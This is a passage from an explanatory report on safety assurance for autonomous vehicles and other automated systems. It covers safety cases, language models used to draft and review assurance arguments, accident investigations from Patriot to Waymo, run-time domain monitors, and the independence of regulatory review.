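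The objection still applies to newer proposals. Herd and Heinemann's method for updating a safety case from live data uses the same three quantities (belief, disbelief and uncertainty) as several of the methods that failed, so it should be tested in the same way. Gohar and colleagues warn that people can also manipulate confidence measures to create an illusion of rigour. In the DeepMind review, two of the team tried a formal method of weighing the evidence. They valued the discipline it imposed but did not find the results directly useful. Calculating the numbers therefore seems worthwhile for what reviewers can learn about the argument, such as which claims rest on the same recordings, but a regulator shouldn't approve a van on the basis of its safety case's score.

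### Language models as authors and critics

Engineers have begun to use language models both to write safety arguments and to review them. In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang tested model-written safety cases for the software of a Chinese driving system. Two NASA engineers, Graydon and Lehman (2025), noticed growing enthusiasm for the idea among people who work on certification. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, they tried to find out "whether there was any science behind the buzz".

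One reason for caution about using models to write assurance cases, even if they write them well, is that engineers can find gaps in the evidence by writing the case themselves. In the talk *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, Bloomfield (2025) distinguished engineers who produce a good case despite their struggle from those who produce one because of it. An engineer might discover that winter recordings are missing while trying to justify a claim about winter, and would lose that chance if a model wrote the justification instead.

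Model-written cases could also make the reviewers' task harder. In the example of the 100 developers, reviewers were useful because the dangerous systems had less convincing cases. If a model wrote equally fluent cases for all 100, that difference would shrink, at least for reviewers who judge the prose more than the evidence. Reviewers may therefore want to know whether a person or a model wrote a case. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes software trained to tell the two apart. It warns that people may find this difficult, particularly when a system has very many safety requirements.

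Using a model as a critic is easier to defend than relying on it for reassurance. Suppose it raises 200 doubts about the van's safety case and only ten are serious. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each doubt can check all 200 in 50 hours, a small fraction of the time the DeepMind review took. Dismissing a mistaken doubt takes only those few minutes, but a mistaken reassurance could leave a fault in the van.

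The experiments so far don't establish how good the critics are. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) observes that earlier studies used models to produce defeaters but didn't systematically evaluate their quality, and it proposes software to score them. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) reports that no earlier work on system assurance had used language models to automate the review itself, and it uses explicit logical rules to support that task. Many of the published experiments used GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o, which are far behind the models available in late 2026, so today's critics are probably better. The main gap in the evidence is the lack of safety cases whose faults are already known. Without them, researchers can't calculate what share of the serious faults any critic, human or machine, finds.

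### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Safety cases have been a legal requirement in several industries for decades, but hardly anyone has tested whether they reduce accidents. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) call the empirical evidence "weak" in *Safety Cases*, a notable admission because all three work at the University of York, where colleagues developed Goal Structuring Notation. The main review of whether the method works relied on published papers and interviews with its users. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins considered reports from large projects such as the Channel Tunnel little more than detailed anecdotes.

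They do not conclude that safety cases are useless. The evidence for most other safety activities is no better, because accidents are rare and companies keep their records private. But a safety case takes money and engineers' time away from other work, so to be worthwhile it would have to do more good than alternatives such as an extra year of testing.

Habli and colleagues sketch a study that could help settle the question by comparing three ways of justifying aircraft software: a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log, and the usual DO-178C records. Researchers would first interview and observe engineers to find out whether they better understood how software failures contribute to hazards. They would then count safety events caused by the software over five years of operation. Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference for a familiar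 system, such as wheel brakes on a piloted airliner, but much more for an uncrewed aircraft that taxis by itself. If so, such arguments would be most useful where reviewers have the least experience.

Such a study would be expensive, and few companies would agree to justify the same software three times. A trial of reviewers would be cheaper. Researchers could take a driving system that runs in a simulator and plant a dangerous fault in half of the copies, such as detection that slows down when the sun is low. Teams of engineers who didn't know which copies had the fault would test them and write the safety cases, so that any confirmation bias would be real. One group of reviewers would receive the full safety cases, a second would receive the same evidence without the argument, and a third would receive a completed checklist of the kind Leveson prefers. The researchers would count how many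 dangerous copies each group approved and how many safe ones it rejected.

The trial wouldn't need to be very large. If reviewers catch half of the dangerous copies without a structured argument and 70 per cent with one, about 90 judgements of dangerous copies in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Thirty reviewers per group could provide these if each judged three dangerous copies and three safe ones, but the researchers would want more reviewers because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.

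Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the results would need a check against real accidents. The new UN rules make this check possible because approval authorities will receive a safety case for each system and then reports of how it performs on the road. Independent reviewers could grade every safety case before release and seal the grades. After a few years, researchers would compare the grades with each fleet's injuries per kilometre, adjusted for the streets where it drives. With about 30 systems, they would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between good grades and low injury rates. The observed correlation might well be weaker, because the systems with the worst safety cases should never reach the road.

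## How far real operation departs from the conditions the approval assumed

Even a flawless safety argument covers only the conditions it describes. If the parcel van's developer argues soundly that the van is safe on ordinary Edinburgh streets, and festival crowds then fill those streets, the approval no longer covers the van's operation, even though no reviewer has made a mistake. Some engineers expect better specifications to close most of this gap between intended and actual conditions, while others think that open streets will keep producing failures that no specification listed.

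### Where the gap opens

People want something from a machine, engineers specify part of it, developers build a system that roughly meets the specification, and operators use that system in some setting. Part of what people wanted can be lost at each step.

| Stage | The parcel van | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted | It delivers parcels without hurting anyone | |
| Specified | It gives way to anyone within 2 m of its path | A child 3 m away who is about to chase a ball |
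| Built | Its network finds nearly every pedestrian in the test recordings | People under large umbrellas |
| Used | It drives in Edinburgh in August | Crowds that walk in the road |

Testing the van against its specification can reveal the problem with the umbrellas but not the one with the child, because the van meets its specification when it ignores her. *The Safety of Autonomy* attributes such omissions from the specification partly to "partially or implicitly defined objectives". The safety engineer Simon Burton and others have called the difference between what people want and what engineers specify a "semantic gap".

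*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) recommends causal models of the system and its environment as a partial remedy. For the van, such a model might be a diagram in which rain leads to wet roads, which increase braking distance, and to umbrellas, which hide people. Engineers can follow each path to a possible injury and check that some requirement blocks it. A list of hazards might include rain once and miss that it makes the van detect people later and take longer to stop at the same time. However, the diagram will still omit any cause that nobody thought to include.

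### ISO 21448

ISO 21448, a 2022 car industry standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", addresses harm that occurs when nothing has broken. It covers cases in which a specification is incomplete or a component reaches its performance limit, and some condition on the road, such as low sun, turns that weakness into a hazard. The standard divides scenarios into four groups.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
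|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian crosses at noon on a dry road, and the van stops | A pedestrian crosses a wet road in low sun, and the van may not see her |
| **Unknown** | A street market that nobody considered, which the van happens to pass slowly | A child climbs onto the back of the van |

Developers deal with known unsafe scenarios by improving the van or restricting where it drives. They look for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road tests. Before release, they must argue that the remaining risk from both known and unknown unsafe scenarios is acceptably low.

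Nobody can count the unknown unsafe scenarios, so developers have to estimate the risk from how often they still encounter new ones. A software update can also make a scenario unsafe again. Engineers still have to fix the unsafe scenarios they know about, which proved difficult in the most recent of the four cases below.

### Patriot, 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. An American F-16 pilot later fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

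The British board of inquiry found that the battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The computer's criteria for such missiles covered designs from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been limited to the Iraqi threat. The Tornado's identification equipment did not respond to the battery, probably because of a power fault. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and were trained to react quickly and trust the system.

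The failed assumption was that an object that flies like a missile and doesn't identify itself is an enemy missile. This would have been reasonable under the heavy missile attack that the Patriot's designers had planned for. But Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles in that war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in airspace shared with some 60 Patriot units. The Defense Science Board, the Pentagon advisory panel, pointed out in 2005 that with millions of possible encounters, even very unlikely errors could kill friendly crews. For instance, a system that mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile in one encounter in a million would shoot down two aircraft in two million encounters.

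Evidence against the assumption already existed. According to the board, the identification equipment had performed poorly in many training exercises, and its members were puzzled that nobody had had the will to fix it. This was a failure to act on a known unsafe scenario. Before the war, analysts could also have compared the expected numbers of friendly flights and missiles.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

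On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2026) quotes the summary by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. The car was approaching at 45 mph and detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was more than 100 m away. With the brakes assumed for the van in earlier examples, it could have stopped in about 50 m. But the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

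According to the NTSB's full report, Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk. It labelled the pedestrian as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was moving into the car's lane. Once it detected the danger, it waited a second before acting, because Uber wanted to avoid needless braking. Uber had also ruled out automatic emergency braking in such situations and relied on the human operator to step in. The operator was looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

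Uber had therefore wrongly assumed that pedestrians use crosswalks and that an operator would catch whatever the software missed. A track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle across the road mid-block would have exposed the first mistake. The second was more serious, because the operator was the main reason to think an unfinished system was safe enough for public roads. Uber could easily have checked this assumption by watching recordings from the camera already pointed at the operator. Uber also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking when the computer was driving. In simulations, that braking avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations.

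The NTSB found that the operator's distraction was the probable cause of the crash and that Uber's inadequate safety culture led to several contributing failures. Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. The car stopped, then pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

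The consultancy Exponent, which investigated the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Cruise's software responded to side impacts by moving the car out of traffic. One of the car's cameras recorded the woman's legs throughout, but the software did not keep track of her.

Cruise designed its cars to move out of traffic after minor collisions, which is sensible, but it assumed that they would classify each collision correctly. In its recall of 950 cars, the company estimated that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury would have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven roughly 5 million driverless miles by then, so at those rates the chance of meeting such a crash was between 5 and 39 per cent. More road testing was therefore unlikely to reveal the problem in time. A track test with a dummy trapped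 under the car could have revealed it in an afternoon, if someone had asked what the car would do after misclassifying a collision.

Regulators learned about the dragging late. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees knew about it before the company met officials the next day. Staff planned to rely on the crash video to show what happened and did not mention the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing all of the video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the part up to the first stop. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, later fined Cruise $1.5 million because its first written reports also left out the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following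 month.

In-service monitoring partly worked in this case. The car recorded its own failure, and within hours the company understood that its cars could do something the approval had not allowed for, but the authority that had to decide whether they could keep driving did not know this.

### Waymo and closed freeway lanes, 2026

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but in 2026 they repeatedly drove into areas that road crews had closed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the first 13 entries into these areas, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the figures for the autumn.

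| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 16 June | Waymo starts to install a software fix |
| 25 June | Waymo starts to return to freeways |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
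| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

The spring failures had two causes, according to the recall report. In some cases the software did not recognise the construction zone, which is a fault in what Waymo built. In others it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, as a car would if it drove through a row of cones to avoid a slow lorry. This looks more like a fault in what Waymo specified.

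California's approval process could not easily have excluded these places, because a map of approved roads can leave out a freeway but not a closure that appears overnight on an approved one. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), a manufacturer names its own operational design domain when it applies to the DMV, which must be satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. The DMV expanded Waymo's area in January 2024, March 2025 and November 2025.

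The assumption that June's fix had dealt with closed lanes in general failed in the autumn. Waymo could have gathered better evidence. By the 3/n rule, its cars would have needed to handle about 3,000 closures without error to show with 95 per cent confidence that they enter fewer than one in 1,000. If 100 test cars with a specialist at the wheel each met two closures a night, that would take 15 nights. Waymo began to return to freeways nine days after it started to install the fix. The recall report does not say how many closures the cars handled correctly, so outsiders can't calculate an error rate from the entries.

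The entries also came in clusters, with five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes three cars that entered the same closure on 5 November. Because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistakes, a company could close a stretch of road to its whole fleet as soon as one car goes wrong there.

On 6 November a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV then found "an imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective actions. Waymo stopped its driverless freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including those outside California.

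On 19 November the company filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second followed a collision at a junction, where a Waymo had obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had completed that fix on 6 November. At the end of the month, its only fix for closed lanes was still to keep its cars off freeways. Potter reports that the DMV has given no date for lifting the ban and first wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

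Nobody was hurt in the closed lanes. The ban still seems justified, because road workers often have only cones between them and fast traffic, and because a fix Waymo had considered good enough in June had not worked.

### How a system might notice that it has left its domain

One sub-claim in the van's safety case is that the van detects when it is about to leave its operational design domain and stops safely. Run-time monitors can act on a warning that the van is about to leave the domain, but they need a source for that warning.

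Map and weather checks, the simplest method, compare the van's position, the time and the weather forecast with the approved conditions. They are reliable for anything that can be looked up. After trouble with flooded roads, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, and all affected vehicles had these changes by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA. Similar checks could have kept the cars out of the Phoenix construction zones, which road crews had planned in advance, but they can't help with a roadblock that police have just set up.

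Out-of-distribution detection checks whether a camera image resembles the images used to train the network. In one common version, the network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the detector measures how far the new image's list is from those of the training images. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the scene as unfamiliar.

Detectors of unfamiliar scenes make far more errors when those scenes resemble familiar ones. In OpenOOD v1.5, a public benchmark from 2023, the best detectors ranked an unfamiliar image as stranger than a familiar one about 95 per cent of the time when the two were very different, but only about 80 per cent of the time when they were similar. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Detectors built for roads do better at their narrower task. In 2024 Delić, Grcić and Šegvić reported one that found 95 per cent of the pixels belonging to unfamiliar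 objects while wrongly flagging about 2 per cent of the others. For obstacles on the road ahead, the false-alarm rate was about 0.2 per cent. Newer detectors have probably improved on these results. However, the road tests used only a few hundred photographs, which is too few to measure rare misses.

Even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it checks ten images a second, catches 95 per cent of those from outside the domain and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It will raise a false alarm about every ten seconds. If one image in 10,000 really comes from outside the domain, only about one alarm in 100 will be correct. Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the system responds, which filters out brief glitches but not false alarms from a strange shadow that stays in view for half a minute.

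A dangerous scene may also look familiar. Waymo's cars had surely encountered many traffic cones before they drove between the ones in the Bay Area. They misinterpreted the row of cones, and a detector that compares images might not have flagged it as unusual.

A neural network usually attaches a confidence to each answer, but Ovadia and colleagues at Google showed in 2019 that these figures become less reliable as conditions move away from the training data. A common alternative is to train several networks separately and treat disagreement between them as a warning. If five networks put the chance of a pedestrian at 90, 15, 60, 5 and 80 per cent, an autonomous van should slow down whatever the average is.

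Uber's car had a crude signal of this kind but did not use it. By three seconds before the impact, the software had already changed its label for the woman at least three times. The car was then about 60 m away and still had room to stop. She would probably have survived if the car had been programmed to brake for any object near its path that it could not consistently identify. That rule would also have caused more needless braking, which Uber was trying to reduce.

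A vehicle that detects conditions outside its approved domain must also respond safely. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo on a faster road could detect a lane that might be too flooded to cross, slow down, and still not stop. Stopping can also cause problems, especially when a whole fleet leaves its domain at once. San Diego's transit agency objected to Waymo's expansion partly because stopped cars might block its trolley tracks, and cited a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 as an example.

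### Better specification or an open world

In all four cases, the missing item was ordinary. People cross roads away from crosswalks, friendly aircraft fly home with faulty equipment, crash victims end up under cars, and road crews close lanes at night. Any experienced driver or pilot could have listed these. This is the best evidence that engineers can narrow the gap with better specifications, and it suggests they should spend less time on exotic scenarios and more on asking police officers, road workers and pilots what they see every week.

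Hindsight makes this argument look stronger than it is. Appicharla warns that people who know how an accident ended exaggerate what others could have foreseen. An engineer in 2017 who listed everything as ordinary as a woman pushing a bicycle would have had many thousands of items and nothing to show which one would matter. The four cases are also a biased sample, because they are accidents that investigators have explained, and nearly any accident looks ordinary once explained.

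Supporters of the open-world view expect that the list of operating conditions will never be complete. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) argues that, because automated vehicles operate in an open context, developers can no longer justify a release simply by collecting the evidence from each stage of development. Burton and colleagues accept that some uncertainty will remain however good the causal models become. They recommend that developers keep revising the assurance argument and be open about how strong its claims are.

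A calculation shows why the disagreement matters. Suppose the van fails 100 times per million kilometres in each of two cities. The first city has 100 kinds of failure, each occurring once per million kilometres. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per billion kilometres. The van drives 3 million kilometres in each city, and its engineers permanently fix every kind of failure they see.

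| | First city | Second city |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of failure at the start | 100 | 100,000 |
| Kinds seen and fixed | About 95 | About 300 |
| Failures per million km afterwards | About 5 | About 99.7 |

The same effort removes 95 per cent of the failures in the first city and almost none in the second. Philip Koopman, who proposed conditions for deploying cars on limited evidence, calls the second pattern a heavy tail. If real streets are like the first city, a developer can reasonably promise to fix what it finds. If they are like the second, fixing particular failures will barely help, and the van needs a general way to cope with surprises, such as slowing down whenever its uncertainty is high.

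### Counting new kinds of failure

The figure that would best distinguish the two cities is how often new kinds of failure appear per million miles. A statistical method from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, which ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see, gives a way to calculate it. If a fleet has had N failures, and f₁ kinds of failure have occurred exactly once, then

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ f₁/N

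The rate at which new kinds of failure appear is the share of failures expected to be new multiplied by the number of failures per kilometre. This equals f₁, the number of kinds seen only once, divided by the kilometres driven. Suppose the vans have had 200 failures, including near misses, in 10 million km, and 25 kinds have occurred only once. About one in eight further failures should then be of a new kind, and about 2.5 new kinds should appear per million kilometres. If 50 kinds have occurred only once by 20 million km, the rate has not fallen, and the open-world view looks right. If only five have, the rate is a tenth of what it was.

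Waymo's recalls allow a very rough version of this count. By the end of June 2025 its cars had driven about 96 million driverless miles, and it had issued recalls for three kinds of failure: misjudging the path of a towed pickup, hitting a utility pole, and hitting gates and chains. Since then its cars have driven roughly 250 million more miles, and it has recalled its software for at least four new kinds: moving off while a school bus was still stopped, and mishandling floodwater, closed freeway lanes, and officers directing traffic. The observed rate has fallen from about one new kind per 32 million miles to about one per 60 million. But if the true rate had stayed constant, there would still be about a 30 per cent chance of at least three of the seven appearing in the first 96 million miles. The recalls therefore favour the more hopeful view only slightly and are far from conclusive.

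Recalls are also a poor measure, because a company or regulator has to decide that a failure deserves one. A proper count would need to include near misses and smaller errors, sorted into categories fixed in advance. Otherwise a developer could lower the rate of new kinds of failure by calling every mistake "a perception error", and a critic could raise it by treating each arrangement of cones as a new kind. The count should also separate failures in places where the system has long operated from failures in new ones. Waymo's cars met closed freeway lanes because they had started to drive on freeways, so that failure is weak evidence about whether new kinds of failure are becoming rarer on the city streets where they have driven for years.

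If the operating area stays the same, a large fleet can drive the necessary distance. Waymo's cars have driven 61.5 million miles in California since 2023, according to figures from the California State Assembly. If they drove that far again on the same roads without a new kind of serious failure, the 3/n rule would support a rate of such failures below one per 20 million miles.

Regulators should also ask how often a known failure returns after a fix, and the recent evidence on this is worse. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the software, but Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 after many more violations, most of them after the update. The problem with closed lanes also returned after a fix. Both problems were already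 known and unsafe, in ISO 21448's terms, when they recurred, so a longer list of scenarios would not have prevented them. Waymo needed stronger proof that its repairs worked before relying on them.

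## Who checks the evidence and what they are allowed to see

In every approach described so far, the developer produces most of the evidence and usually pays for the checking too. Even a sound safety case gives little protection if its reviewers depend on the developer for their salaries, see only a summary, or cannot reject it. Regulators learned the risk of incomplete evidence when Cruise staff did not mention that one of the company's cars had dragged a pedestrian.

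### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who pays | What the checker can see | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification, as for American cars | The manufacturer | Everything, because the manufacturer checks itself | Nobody outside the company before sale, though the regulator can seek a recall later |
| Delegated staff, as at Boeing | The manufacturer, which employs them | Nearly everything | The delegated employee, or the regulator if it hears of the problem |
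| Third-party assessor, as for some machinery in the EU | The manufacturer, which usually chooses the assessor | The technical file and the results of the assessor's own tests | The assessor |
| Government test office, as in the Pentagon | Taxpayers | Whatever the armed forces' testers and contractors supply | The office can reject a test plan, but other officials decide whether to buy the weapon |

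Assessors with more access to the evidence tend to be less independent of the manufacturer. A Boeing engineer can ask a colleague in person why a number changed, while a government tester may wait weeks for the same answer, but Boeing also decides the engineer's pay. The same problem will arise under the new UN vehicle rules, which rely on audits by national authorities.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets manufacturers' employees make many of the checks on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 people worked in the unit that did this, overseen by a few dozen FAA staff. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

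In both crashes, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. The first version acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when both the nose angle and the g-force were high, and could move the stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where it could act without a g-force reading and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time.

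Some FAA engineers knew that MCAS had been extended, but the officials who set pilot training did not. Those officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual because they thought it still had its original, narrow scope. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived them. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots. An international panel of regulators found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, and so could not judge it independently.

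Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and correct it within about four seconds. The NTSB found that the company had tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, without simulating the sensor failure that would cause the movement. In a real failure, the pilots also had to deal with a shaking control column and false speed and altitude warnings. According to a House of Representatives investigation, one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this pilot's response, but the agency did not.

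The delegated staff had access, but it did little good. An outsider who asked to see the simulator test would probably have noticed the missing warnings, but would first have had to know that MCAS had become a different function.

A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA must approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and managers who interfere with those employees face fines. The FAA also can't delegate checks on new or critical design features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how people will respond. This last rule addresses the failure most directly because it keeps the unfamiliar parts of a design with the regulator and leaves routine ones to the company.

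The law did not remove the conflict of interest. In 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against these employees, but managers could still punish them through pay and the order of layoffs.

### Learned safety functions in machinery

Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, manufacturers can still assess most machines themselves. But if a safety function uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", they can no longer self-certify and must go to a notified body, a private or public assessor that a member state has authorised.

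The regulation would cover a robot that loads the parcel van at its depot and relies on a learned component to stop when a worker comes near. It doesn't cover cars on public roads or weapons. The notified body could either examine the robot's design and a specimen, or approve and audit the manufacturer's whole quality system. The technical file for an autonomous machine must describe the system's limits, its data, and how the developers tested it.

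The manufacturer still chooses and pays the assessor, which gives assessors a reason to be lenient. The regulation limits this by requiring the manufacturer to declare that it hasn't submitted the same application to another assessor, and by forbidding assessors to link their staff's pay to the number or results of assessments. The word "self-evolving" may leave a larger gap. A manufacturer could argue that a network frozen after training doesn't evolve, so the manufacturer can assess it itself, although a frozen network can fail to detect a worker just as easily as one that keeps learning.

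### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in combat or in tests. The office oversees the armed forces' own tests and reports to the defense secretary and Congress. It is independent of the companies that make the weapons and the services that want them.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's weapons testing office to shrink from 94 people to about 45. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel*, he cited an internal review that found "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" slowing weapons delivery. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year and wanted to place more trust in the military services and combatant commands. A former senior official objected that Hegseth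 had not said in his memorandum who carried out the review or why 30 was the right number of civilians.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026). It found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity for oversight. Remaining staff had more programmes than they could handle, some in fields they did not know. They told the auditors that weapons with undocumented shortfalls were now more likely to reach troops. The order also stopped work on a support contract, which disrupted access to test data for about two months.

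| | Before the order | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Of these, in the air, naval, space and land teams | 62 | 17 | 28 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 | 173 | 173 |
| Programmes per post in those teams | 4.3 | 10.2 | 6.2 |

The first three rows come from GAO's figures, and the last two columns use the list for the 2025 financial year. The office has regained some posts, but each specialist still has nearly 50% more programmes than before, even though the office dropped 92 from its list.

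A service that has spent years asking for a weapon is a poor sole judge of whether it works, though the department has a point about duplication, because the services run their own tests. About a year after the cuts, the order to rewrite Directive 3000.09 called for rigorous testing. In August, members of both armed services committees complained in a letter to Hegseth that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website (Office of Senator Warren (2026)). Outsiders had used those reports to learn which weapons had failed their tests.

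### Tesla's European approval

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which the company now calls Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, steers, brakes and changes lanes while a human driver watches. The driver remains responsible, so the system isn't fully autonomous. But a neural network does most of the driving, and the dispute over its approval shows how such a system is checked in practice.

Tesla's published case, *Article 39*, explains that the network does not fit the UN rules for driver assistance. Tesla therefore applied for an exemption that EU law offers to new technology that is at least as safe as the rules require. One country's authority has to approve the system first and then ask the others to agree. The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved it on 10 April 2026 for use in the Netherlands.

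Tesla reports 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions in North America when its system is in use than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. It acknowledges that the comparisons don't control for weather, time of day or traffic density, so the difference may reflect owners using the system where driving is easier. In Europe, Tesla's professional drivers covered 793,000 miles without a collision that the company attributes to the system. By the 3/n rule, that supports a collision rate below about one in 264,000 miles, which is roughly the rate at which human drivers have injury crashes in the American cities where Waymo operates. This is a respectable result for a car with a trained driver ready to take over, but it is weak evidence of how safe the system is with ordinary owners and can't be used to estimate the rate of deaths.

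Seven traffic-safety researchers who examined Tesla's studies for Reuters thought the European mileage was too small to compare crash rates, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), which carries the investigation. Tesla had used substitutes such as hard braking, honking and indicator use, some of which are poor guides to danger. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla also gave regulators American figures that compared crashes severe enough to set off airbags with a national rate that included much milder ones.

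The RDW, the approval authority, replied that it had not relied on those figures. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs of its own and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. The RDW's data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics, and the RDW compared the system with recent Teslas rather than with older cars. It now requires safety reports monthly instead of annually. By June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents".

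That is a much more serious review than self-certification. But the RDW has not published the results, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 1,000 runs went wrong or what counts as a relevant incident. Tesla asked the RDW in 2024 to keep the file confidential. The RDW says it made its own decision to protect trade secrets, and six other European regulators also refuse to release test data, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *特斯拉施压，欧洲监管机构对FSD安全测评数据保密* (2026). By September, five countries had accepted the Dutch certificate without tests of their own (Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*), so approvals in six countries, including the Netherlands, rested on one review that the public can't read.

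**The road-safety council's objections.** The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, sent the RDW nine questions in April. ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asks for published evidence that the system improves safety beyond the automatic braking and lane-keeping that EU law already requires. In June the council urged ministers elsewhere to wait for answers "in public, and by someone other than the manufacturer". Its letter raised four objections:

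- Nobody has shown independently that the system improves safety without adding new risks.
- American authorities are investigating the US version for running red lights and for failing to warn drivers when its cameras can't see well.
- Drivers pay less attention as a system appears more capable, and nothing shows that monitoring them removes this effect over months of use.
- Europe has no independent body to investigate crashes that involve such systems.

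The third objection is probably the most important, because the RDW's safety claim depends on strict monitoring of the driver. Popa reports that owners in the United States have defeated Tesla's monitoring with sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves. The Dutch minister nevertheless refused to pause or reopen the approval (DutchNews, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*).

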